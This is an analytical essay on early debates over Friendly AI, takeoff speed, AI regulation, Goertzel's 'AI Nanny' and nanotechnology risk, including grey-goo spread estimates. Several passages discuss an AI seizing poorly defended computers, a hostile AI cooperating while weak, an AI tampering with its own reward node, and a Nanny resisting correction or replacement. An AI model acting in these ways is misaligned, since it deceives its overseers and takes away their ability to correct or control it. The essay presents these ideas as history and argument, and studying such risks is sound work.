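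Upgrading a mind safely requires testing the changes, and den Otter proposed testing them on copies of himself. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed afterwards. Den Otter suggested altering them so that they had no free will, or merging the good ones back into the original. He added that a copy that objected could do little, since the original would be faster and would control the experiment. That answer weakens his case for trusting minds that start out human, because the first upload in his plan would begin by exploiting people exactly like him.

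Den Otter also worried that opponents of technology might discover AI and do serious damage. Yudkowsky replied that they would damage uploading more, because a programmer can hide an AI project with encryption software, while an uploading project is much harder to hide. If he was right, any general crackdown on dangerous research would tend to put AI ahead of enhancement, the reverse of what den Otter wanted.

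In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that enhancing human intelligence before building superhuman AI would not remove the risk. The first superhuman mind would face problems that no human could foresee, whether it began as a person or a program, and whether it arrived tomorrow or in a million years. But waiting could still improve the odds, because enhanced people might find mistakes in a theory of Friendliness that nobody in 2001 could see, provided they were wiser as well as quicker.

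### Hibbard's case for public control

In his 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines, Hibbard assumed that people would build superhuman AI and asked who would choose its values. He expected the Singularity to transform power relations, and rich and powerful people to see this coming and try to turn it to their advantage. Individual researchers might want to serve humanity, but their employers would choose the AI's values, with companies choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power.

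Hibbard also explained how a well-meaning researcher would lose control of a breakthrough. The researcher might publish it, sell it, or make it while working for someone else, and in each case a wealthy organisation would end up with it. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, which Hibbard said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop. He thought the dangerous ones would be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

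Hibbard proposed a mass political movement to force elected governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor its development. He compared such regulation to the rules that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. At the Institute's request, he drafted a regulation that he thought a government could enforce. He accused the Institute's members of a contempt for the democratic process that reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

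The obvious weakness in his plan is that it asked governments, which were among the organisations he feared, to restrain themselves. Voters can sometimes force them to, but this is harder when the work is secret and officials say national security depends on it. A law in one country also does not bind the others, which brings back Yudkowsky's worry about who takes the lead.

Hibbard was partly answering the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky had argued that regulation would make AI less safe. Every proposal Yudkowsky had heard was for some feature that an AI could never remove or override. He expected politicians to like such rules because they sound strong, and to probably see the parts of his own theory as loopholes. For example, if an AI treated its programmers' instructions as evidence, a legislator might think the design permitted disobedience and ban it.

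He was no more hopeful about a panel of distinguished scientists. He thought it would help only if at least one leading project understood Friendliness less well than the panel did, and that it might do more harm by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. He asked why a committee that could not work out how to build an AI would be able to work out how to make one Friendly. Hibbard's comparison with cars suggests an answer, which is that safety inspectors can notice failing brakes without being able to design a better car than the manufacturer.

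### What a law can check

Yudkowsky's strongest objection was about verification. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a nanotechnological device encrypts its own blueprint, as one of Foresight's guidelines recommends. With more effort, they could check whether an AI contains the structures he had proposed, but not whether its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their reasons to it. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring modular code, meaning code divided into cleanly separated parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He therefore preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory and could judge each project for themselves.

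He concluded that no law a court can check could guarantee that the AI will be Friendly. That is probably true, but Hibbard didn't need a guarantee. Laws against dangerous cars don't prevent every crash. A law could still limit who may run the largest machines, or make a company pay for harm it should have foreseen, without defining Friendliness. In a case of the second kind, California's attorney general sued the AI company OpenAI, alleging recklessness with its models, according to a 2026 opinion article on the Hoover Institution's website. The article's title calls such suits "lawfare" that could crush the state's future.

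A court can examine an allegation of recklessness, so the suit suggests that the law can be applied to AI before anyone can verify Friendliness. It is much weaker evidence that a state can slow AI down. Filing a lawsuit doesn't stop a company from training its next model, and a court that acts after the harm offers no protection against a disaster with no survivors. The choice of defendant does fit Hibbard's forecast, since OpenAI is a large company rather than the lone hacker Yudkowsky warned about.

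### Whether the brightest will be the safest

Yudkowsky did not want to leave safety to chance. He thought a natural selection of projects would favour it, because the most advanced ones would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He expected the intelligence needed to build an AI to fall slowly as computers improved, so the project with the cleverest people would be the first able to build one. He also expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would gain little by leaving it out.

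But Yudkowsky named two situations in which this would fail. If money mattered much more than researchers' intelligence, the richest project would win, and everyone's safety would depend on how many AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Hibbard's five-billion-dollar computers fit this situation exactly. If computing power became so plentiful that programmers could evolve an AI instead of designing one, Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. In that case, Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

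The more projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one skips Friendliness. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With ten projects, the chance that none skips it is about 60 per cent. With a hundred, it is 0.6 per cent. Selection by talent does not help here, since the project that cuts corners wins. A rule that kept the number of leading projects small would help, even if nobody could write a law that defined Friendliness.

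Someone can be good at building AI but have poor judgement about what its goals should be. In 1999, Yudkowsky was still planning to let an AI discover its own goals. If he had been as far ahead of everyone else as he hoped, nobody would have had time to correct him.

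## The case for building gradually and learning from it

Ben Goertzel expected people to have time to correct their mistakes. He was already building an AI at Webmind and did not think he needed a theory of Friendliness first. Yudkowsky (2000), in *'friendly AI' research*, told the extropians that Goertzel seemed to imagine a Friendly AI that became more intelligent slowly and still worked "within the context of a human economy". Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. Robin Hanson also doubted the rapid rise, but on the economic grounds that growth came from so many contributors that one project was unlikely to outpace everyone else.

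### Teaching an AI to be good

Goertzel worried more about evil people using AI than about AI becoming evil by itself. In a message that Atkins forwarded to the extropians (*Pointless Re*, 2000), he explained how to program a kind of compassion. The AI's happiness would rise whenever it sensed that those it dealt with were happy. He wrote that AIs with only this motive would become a community of morons babbling supportive nonsense to each other, so he combined it with rewards for finding new patterns and satisfying users. His company's simulations supported his hunch that compassion would then make the whole community more intelligent, but nobody had yet built a large network of such AIs.

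By May 2002 Goertzel was working on a new system called Novamente. In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) accepted that a hard takeoff was plausible, though nobody could estimate how fast the growth would be or whether it would hit a limit. He now disagreed with Yudkowsky about which values would survive it. Goertzel thought that minds naturally put abstract ideas at the top of a hierarchy, where they control the more concrete ideas below. Yudkowsky's design put a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top. Goertzel predicted that an AI would overturn this arrangement as it rewrote itself, although he admitted that his theory of the mind was only a hypothesis. In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, Yudkowsky (2002) identified the point about abstraction as new to their discussions.

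Goertzel wanted programmers to build in the abstract values and teach the rest. Novamente had a component called the PleasureNode, which registered more pleasure when the system created new patterns, knew a wide variety of them, or preserved old ones that had been useful. A program can measure these things from the start, but it can't measure human happiness until it has learned what happiness is. Teachers would therefore raise its pleasure directly when it was among happy people. But Goertzel thought that by the time the AI had its own concept of happiness, its mind might be too complex for anyone to adjust.

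Even if the abstract values survive, they may be bad for people. An AI that values new patterns might find a better use for the matter in a human body, and one that seeks pleasure might tamper with its PleasureNode. Goertzel (2004) conceded part of this in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He considered giving an AI the goal of maximising happiness and growth, but called that goal "definitively un-Friendly" because humans are much less happy than a mind could be. He therefore added choice to the goal, to give the AI a reason not to painlessly replace people with better minds. But when two beings' choices conflict, his rule favours the one whose choice adds more to happiness and growth in the universe, so a human could easily lose to a superintelligence.

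Goertzel had some experience building these systems. In theory, an AI could work out that it should keep itself running because it is useful to others. But his team's early prototypes had to avoid using up all their memory from the start, so the programmers made the system's own health a basic goal. Yudkowsky had warned against turning a subgoal into a supergoal in this way. Goertzel thought programmers might be able to remove the goal later, but said nobody could settle that without much more experience. He thought nobody should make definite claims about the right way to build a moral AI until researchers had moderately intelligent ones to experiment with.

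By 2007 Goertzel was planning to put AI "babies" into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where ordinary users would play with them and teach them. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) asked what would happen if such a baby became superintelligent with the moral stability of a teenage boy. Goertzel's plan assumes that the AI will mature morally before it becomes superintelligent.

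### The "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about any subject. Goertzel had the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The Institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and he stayed on as an adviser.

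In 2010, many people influenced by the Singularity Institute commented on Goertzel's blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) attributed these comments to the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this belief, so he constructed one himself from four premises.

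| Premise | Goertzel's opinion |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, but he was not convinced |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose its respect for them | Doubtful, because human values have taken many forms and survived many changes |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human |
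| A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without a provably Friendly design will very probably produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist | Unknown until researchers have studied early AGIs |

He accepted that the conclusion made sense given its premises. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but thought that showing that something frightening is possible was very different from showing that it is likely.

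His reply about fragile values is the weakest of these. Human values have changed a great deal, but always among people with similar brains and needs, and an AGI could change in ways no human culture has. He himself had written in 2002 that nobody should expect an AGI built differently from a human brain to share modern Western moral rules of its own accord.

Goertzel's case against demanding a proof of safety is more convincing. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists may later revise. It also needs an exact definition of "safe", and Goertzel thought people know their values mostly through experience and empathy, which they can't easily put into a formula. He also suspected that any mind running on realistic hardware has to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing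 power to build. These are good reasons not to wait for a guarantee, but theory could still help people choose a safer design without proving it safe.

Goertzel wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, game characters and robot servants, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. The researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build a guardian. He too wanted a theory before anyone built a superintelligence, but he thought researchers could develop it only by working with real AGIs.

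Building gradually works only if the early systems stay weak long enough and their behaviour is a good guide to what stronger ones will do. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a hostile AI would cooperate while it was weak, so good behaviour in an early system is limited evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. But experiments can reveal plenty of mistakes that an AI has no reason or ability to hide.

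Goertzel also argued that waiting would do harm, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AGI could help to cure, and because AGI might protect humanity from nanotechnology and other dangers. He was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee Friendliness, but they looked for a middle course between holding AGI back and plunging recklessly into the unknown.

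### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) described how he had "gradually and reluctantly" come to think that people might need a temporary guardian before they could safely decide anything else. In 2000 he had considered a global authority that would allow only compassionate AIs onto the Internet, but he dismissed the idea because the Internet was too disorganised and nobody owned it. In 2004 he considered an "AI Big Brother" that would rule humanity, keep the peace and stop people from creating dangerous technologies, but he tentatively preferred to let a well-designed AI grow into a superintelligence.

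He argued that nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that its advance would let fewer people do more damage with less money and skill. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He thought human regulators were too slow to catch them. If the United States gave up AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity and continue. He also thought a permanent halt would be undesirable, and that a guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.

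The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps "as far above humans as humans are above apes". It would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would help end disease and scarcity, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

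Like the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's race, the Nanny would watch for dangers such as nanotechnology and stop them before they could destroy humanity. But it wouldn't have to become a superintelligence first, and it would delay the Singularity while people worked out what kind they wanted. Yudkowsky's Sysop was supposed to be vastly more intelligent than people, and he had set no date for it to step down. The abstract of Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* includes a version of the Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity for ever, which fits badly with his view that a permanent halt is undesirable.

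According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had already rejected the claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. A Nanny that rarely changes itself avoids the difficult problem of keeping its goals through thousands of redesigns. But its programmers still have to give it the right goals before they give it control of the world.

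A Nanny that resists changes to its goals will also resist corrections to them, which is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn from mistakes. Goertzel proposed giving it the additional goal of staying open-minded when thoughtful people suggested that it had misunderstood its instructions. He admitted that it might misunderstand this goal too, and wanted people to get to know such a system before trusting it with much power.

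Critics also cited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that AIs will seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel replied that Omohundro's reasoning was mainly evolutionary and applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny wouldn't have. But as Bailey reported it in 2007, Omohundro's argument was about rational agents. Resources and survival help an agent achieve almost any goal, whether or not it has rivals. Goertzel's own specification would lead the Nanny to protect itself, since it requires the Nanny to suppress any technology that could stop it from doing its job. That might include a replacement people were building for a faulty Nanny.

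### Hanson's objection from economic growth

In September 1998, when the extropians discussed Vinge's essay, Hanson questioned whether faster thinking would lead to explosive growth (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became enormously faster, but progress hardly sped up. He concluded that there was no simple link between processor speed and growth.

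Hal Finney replied that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter much, but that in a few decades they would do most of it. Hanson answered that even if computing power determined the rate of growth, the economy would double perhaps every two years. Output would then grow 32-fold in a decade, which would be extraordinary but still give people years to react. Finney also suggested that laboratories might produce ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson thought this had long been true and was one limit on growth.

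Hanson then considered a version of Yudkowsky's doubling arithmetic in which the first doubling takes two years and computing power becomes infinite after four. This assumes that twice as much thinking produces the next doubling in half the time. Hanson did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the time. He believed their number had grown over the previous half-century without a matching gain in the speed of hardware progress, though he asked whether anyone had figures.

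His objection matters because each doubling may take more work than the last. In the table below, computers do all the research, so doubling their speed doubles the work they do each month.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for the first four doublings | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 24, 12, 6, 3 | 48 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 24, 18, 13.5, 10.1 | 96 months |
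| Twice as much | 24, 24, 24, 24 | Never |
| Three times as much | 24, 36, 54, 81 | Never |

If the work doubles each time, the result is ordinary exponential growth. Damien Sullivan, another participant, expected something like this. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why taking this process further should lead to explosive growth.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky replied that his arithmetic was meant only to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can increase intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, so the history of human progress is no longer a guide to its future. Given as much computing power as a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could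 build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and he expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that. But feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, since every row of the table includes feedback. He also needed a reason to think that the work would not become harder as fast as the AI became better at it.

Hanson also thought that progress in AI depended on many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to acquire, while Yudkowsky expected a few big wins. John Clark asked what would happen if an AI could discover even a billion small insights at an astronomical rate. Hanson asked why anyone should expect such a rate.

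### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would repeatedly use its tools to improve its tools. It would keep the main improvements secret until its costs were low enough for it to take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

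The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to create tools that would help people make better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its inventions had not made it dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

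Yudkowsky thought Hanson was comparing AI with the wrong things. He argued that Engelbart differed from earlier successful "world takeovers", such as the rise of the human brain, mainly in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people write and communicate but didn't make them more intelligent. An AI that improved its own design would also become a better designer. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs would build on their advantages any more than human teams with good tools do.

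Engelbart's failure shows that a group can have the right idea years before everyone else and still not take over anything. It is weaker evidence about a machine that can do the work of the thousands of other people who supplied the missing insights. The human brain is also an imperfect comparison, because other apes could not copy the changes that made humans more intelligent, whereas AI companies can hire each other's staff and read each other's papers.

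Hanson thought such leaks would decide how far the winner pulled ahead. He argued that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier innovations, mainly because information had become easier to copy. Yudkowsky agreed that leaks and shared standards mattered, but thought AI projects with different values would be less willing to share than Engelbart had been with his fellow scientists. He also suggested one AI might seize poorly defended computers across the Internet and then defend them against other AIs.

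### What the speed of takeoff means for priorities

If takeoff is slow, people can build AI first and correct mistakes as they find them. Early AIs will fail in ways that do limited damage, and researchers will learn something from each failure that they could not have worked out in advance. On Hanson's view, anyone afraid that one AI project would dominate the rest should also promote whatever keeps competitors close together, such as shared standards. Bailey reported that at the 2007 Singularity Summit, the researcher J. Storrs Hall repeated Hanson's remark that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and are not all dead. Hall credited this partly to outside audits and wanted AI developers to let others inspect their code.

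If takeoff is fast, the first AI to improve itself may be too powerful to correct by the time anyone notices a mistake. Its makers would therefore have to get its goals right, or at least design it to correct them, before it starts improving itself. They would need a theory of how to do this first, even if the theory is slow to develop and there is nothing to test it on.

Yudkowsky's advice to overdesign can make sense even if a fast takeoff is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of one, and a good theory would reduce the risk of extinction in that case from 80 per cent to 40. Working out the theory first would then lower the total risk by 4 percentage points. That is worth a delay unless the delay adds more than 4 points of risk, for example by leaving people exposed to nanotechnology for longer. But if Goertzel was right that theorists can achieve little without real AGIs to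 study, they might reduce the 80 per cent only to 76. The benefit would then be 0.4 points, and a delay that added more risk than that would outweigh it. So the two sides could agree on how likely a fast takeoff is and still disagree about what to do first.

AI progress between 2023 and 2026 looked more like what Goertzel and Hanson had expected. Several companies released increasingly capable models, and competitors kept up with the leaders. Developers studied how people used and misused each model and tried to fix its faults in the next. This record counts against Yudkowsky's early picture of an AI that gets stuck below human level and then suddenly shoots past it. We can't infer from this record how fast progress will be when AIs do nearly all the work of designing their successors, because people were still directing that work in 2026. Goertzel had expected a fairly gradual climb to human-level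 AGI and thought a hard takeoff might follow.

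## Was nanotechnology a deadline?

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnological weapons soon after. He was wrong about the dates, since nobody has built an assembler as of late 2026. Whether he was also wrong about the danger depends on why he thought such weapons would lead to war, how soon they would follow the first working devices, and whether anything less than a superintelligence could have protected people from them.

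### Why nanoweapons seemed less stable than nuclear weapons

In the Plan, Yudkowsky cited two essays that had helped to convince him. One was Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a 1997 Foresight conference. In a January 1999 email, Yudkowsky had called it "the only halfway sane analysis" he had seen.

Gubrud thought nanotechnology would make both arms races and crises unstable. An arms race is unstable if a country gains a lot by building weapons faster than its rival, and a crisis is unstable if a country gains a lot by attacking first.

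He imagined factories that could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A country that started one generation late would have half as many weapons as its rival, and he thought even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. The size of the lead depends heavily on how quickly the factories multiply.

| Time to double | Lead from starting an hour earlier | Lead from starting a week earlier |
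|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | Limited only by raw materials |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| 30 days | 1.001 to 1 | 1.18 to 1 |

If doubling takes a month, a country that discovers its rival's programme a week late has lost very little. Gubrud himself expected early systems to double more slowly than his figure of fifteen minutes and to need special facilities.

Gubrud expected huge numbers of small enemy machines to mingle in the oceans and in orbit, which no country owns. He thought a surprise attack there could strike everywhere at once. The victim could program its machines to hit back automatically, but the attack would reach some of them before the warning did. Missile submarines discourage a surprise nuclear attack because they are hard to find, but Gubrud thought swarms of tiny sensors could find them anywhere.

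Secrecy would make this worse. A country could smuggle in insect-sized devices to disable its rival's weapons at a set time. Countries put up with spying in peacetime, so it would be hard to say when planting these devices became an act of war. If arsenals were new, secret and untested, no government could be confident of its ability to retaliate.

Cheap production creates a problem for arms treaties, which often limit how many weapons each side may have. Airminded's *The nanobot will always get through* (2007) quotes Jürgen Altmann, who wrote a book on military nanotechnology, warning that "nearly unlimited numbers of armaments at little cost" would contradict the idea of such limits. In IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Mike Treder argued that countries able to make everything at home would also have less reason to stay on good terms with their trading partners.

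Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks for some time. But he thought assemblers could eventually dig deep shelters for a whole population within days and produce almost any number of interceptors. A threatened country might respond by building more warheads. Countries had made about 125,000 since 1945, and he could easily imagine nanotechnology raising arsenals into the millions.

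Yudkowsky accepted Gubrud's account of the danger but not his remedy. Gubrud wrote that no country led the race for assemblers "because there isn't any race and no one is even close". He expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed perhaps five years away, to cost billions of dollars, and to end with several countries succeeding at about the same time. He wanted countries to let each other check that nobody was mass-producing weapons, which is easier than checking for nanotechnology itself, and later to have a single international security system. He admitted that these arrangements could collapse if countries kept threatening each other.

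Gubrud also thought that AI capable of running factories and armies would cause much the same instability, even without assemblers. He wrote that perhaps the worst case was for nanotechnology to arrive with advanced AI or after it. Yudkowsky wanted AI to come first. But Gubrud was thinking of rival armies that all had AI, while Yudkowsky hoped that one superintelligence would take control before any army could use nanotechnology.

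Gubrud dismissed escape into space as fantasy. He expected war to follow the settlers, who would perhaps be the first targets, until settlements had spread very far. If he was right, neither Yudkowsky's survival stations nor den Otter's move to Mars would have been safe.

The other essay Yudkowsky cited was Thomas McCarthy's, on molecular nanotechnology and the world system. In March 2000, the Institute for Global Futures Research complained that McCarthy kept writing that nanotechnology *will* do things, without overwhelming evidence that it would. The institute also said that much of his reasoning assumed vast new wealth. Gubrud's argument has a similar weakness, because its most alarming parts assume very fast, fully automatic factories.

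### A slow start

Brown, who had compared an assembler to a space shuttle, doubted that anyone could build assemblers quickly. He thought more ambitious devices, such as "smart matter", would have more distinct parts than all of present civilisation.

This is a good argument against one laboratory suddenly taking over the world, but it is less reassuring about war, because Gubrud's instability arises between roughly equal rivals. Yudkowsky (1999) replied to some of Brown's scenarios that all-powerful nanotechnology would let the winner take over "without much fuss", while primitive nanotechnology, which he expected to come first, would lead to competition and wars fought with "half-baked weapons".

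In July 2000, in the list thread "No nanotech before AI", Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology might start slowly. Engineers might have to put together anything more complicated than raw diamond by hand, watching for errors. The first materials would probably cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, too much for anything but tiny computers, and the price would then fall about tenfold each year. He thought this gradual effect on the economy was probably good.

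At that rate, a price of $1,000 a gram would fall to a dollar a kilogram in six years, and a price of $1 million a gram would do so in nine. Ten tonnes of material for a fighter jet would cost $10 billion at the lower starting price and $10 trillion at the higher one. That cost would fall to $10 million in three to six years.

Yudkowsky still expected military trouble early. He wrote that automated production of raw diamond would be enough to give a country superior fighter jets, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow not long after. For that to happen soon, raw diamond would have to become cheap well before other products did, and he did consider it the easiest thing to make. Even then, other governments would have some time to notice, and they might negotiate or attack before they fell too far behind.

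### How fast replicators could eat the biosphere

In April 2000, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, estimated how quickly grey goo could spread in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000). By his estimate, a very simple self-copying machine would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed them down, its descendants could turn the carbon in all living things into more machines in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

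Several things would slow the machines down. If they drifted on the wind from a single place, they would need about a month to cover the Earth. An accident might start in one place, but an attacker could cut that to 40 minutes by releasing them in a million places. The machines might also run short of certain elements. Freitas calculated that a shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a different design might need less sulphur.

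The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so converting them would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, and in his model an Earth about 4°C warmer could get rid of roughly an extra 10^16 watts. Dividing the heat by that rate gives

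5 × 10^23 ÷ 10^16 = 5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 20 months. Replicators that worked faster would heat the planet more, so people would detect them sooner.

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, was grateful for the numbers but disagreed with the conclusion. The 20-month estimate assumes that the replicators work slowly enough not to raise the temperature noticeably, but Finney pointed out that people would notice the destruction of New York anyway. If the replicators let the average temperature rise to 27°C, Freitas's estimate falls to seven months. Finney also thought 100 megajoules was far too high for machines designed to avoid detection. The time is proportional to the heat released, so the other rows below follow from Freitas's two estimates.

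| Heat released per kilogram | Time if warming stays near 4°C | Time if the average reaches 27°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ, Freitas's assumption | 20 months | 7 months |
| 38 MJ, Freitas's figure for plants | 8 months | 3 months |
| 10 MJ, Finney's example | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| 0.1 MJ, Drexler's theoretical figure | 14 hours | 6 hours |

Robert Bradbury, who had recommended the paper to the list, answered that complaints about its jargon were no reason to object to its numbers. His reply addressed Finney's remarks on the title but not Finney's point about efficiency.

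Freitas also considered "gray dust", airborne replicators that would use sunlight and carbon dioxide to multiply. He calculated that the descendants of a single replicator could block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days, about three and a half hours later. He proposed sweeping the atmosphere with a fine net carried by about 4 × 10^22 tiny robots, but one sweep would take 24 hours. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. The dust would also multiply much more slowly once it had blocked the sunlight it needed, so the defenders could catch up, though people might have to survive a period of darkness first.

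The next day, Yudkowsky sided with Finney and added that the paper dealt with the wrong weapons, because humanity would have to survive diamond jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons before anyone could attack the biosphere with dust. He also objected to Freitas's assumption that one hit from radiation would disable a replicator. The assumption is cautious for showing that a replicator can work, but it may understate the danger, since a tougher replicator could manage with less shielding and multiply faster.

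### Factories that cannot run wild

In "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanotechnology did not need free-living replicators. A factory could hold its molecular machinery in fixed positions and feed it prepared chemicals. It could make parts for another factory, but it could not move around or live off its surroundings. This design would make a grey goo accident much less likely, but it would not stop the factory's owner from making weapons. Phoenix and Drexler thought military competition was the greater problem.

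Other scientists doubted that such factories were possible. In 2003, Drexler debated this with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, in Chemical & Engineering News. Smalley had argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around a chemical reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without them. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, which limits what they can make. Drexler said his factories would use machinery to bring molecules together, without liquid.

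Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things from instructions, but not that a dry factory could build diamond jets. In *Time and Nanotech*, Phoenix wrote that many scientists were unsure whether molecular manufacturing would work, and he called that uncertainty appropriate. Such uncertainty makes a 95 per cent chance of nanotechnology by a particular year look far too confident.

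### Shields and guidelines

Besides a superintelligence, another proposed protection was Drexler's "active shield", which Kurzweil also thought people would need. When Joy objected to the shield, Kurzweil replied that people are better off with an immune system even though some of them get autoimmune diseases.

Freitas estimated that a shield able to check every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would need 10^21 robots, with a total volume of 1,000 cubic metres and using 10 gigawatts of power. He thought defenders would have the advantage because they could stockpile robots in advance, those robots would not have to copy themselves during the fight, and destroying a complicated machine would be easier than building one.

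Finney's best objection was that the shield might come too late. Robots that can inspect every cell on the planet would be among the most advanced products of nanotechnology, so grey goo could destroy the world long before anyone built them. An early warning system and cruder defences would have to cover the years before the shield was ready. Yudkowsky had been even less hopeful in January 1999. He thought shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers but called them "a pipe dream" against replicators built for war.

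The Foresight Institute's guidelines were meant to prevent accidents. According to Yudkowsky, they banned replicators that could survive in nature and required Merkle's broadcast architecture for those kept in vats. He preferred these voluntary rules to the immediate international moratorium that Freitas proposed, which he feared would attract attention and lead to a ban on all nanotechnology. A careful company would probably follow the guidelines, but someone building a weapon would have no reason to.

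In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle wrote that effective defences should be possible but would take significant effort. Like More, they thought blocking research would mainly hold back responsible groups, which might otherwise build those defences.

More recently, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed that countries design a shield openly, before anyone could build it, and then agree to switch it on at the same time. Computers would monitor laboratories and show people their findings only if those findings met conditions agreed in advance. This answers part of Finney's objection, since designers could get a head start. But they estimated that preventing attacks would take as much monitoring as a surveillance state does, and noted that existing surveillance has not stopped the illegal drug trade. They also expected governments to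 be slow to adopt better security, given the weak response to large cyberattacks.

None of these defences was ready in 2000. Yudkowsky had good reasons to doubt a shield, but his alternative was a superintelligence, which nobody yet knew how to build or make safe.

### How the forecasts turned out

Drexler's date of 2015 passed without an assembler, and so did the whole range of dates in which Yudkowsky had been 95 per cent sure that nanotechnology would arrive. No nanowar took place. Everything else depended on the assembler, so these failures are not independent.

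A single failed forecast can still be strong evidence. If Yudkowsky's first curve was symmetrical, it left about a 2.5 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2020. Someone who gave that outcome a 50 per cent chance would have rated it twenty times as likely as he did. His revised estimate, which predicted an earlier arrival, did even worse.

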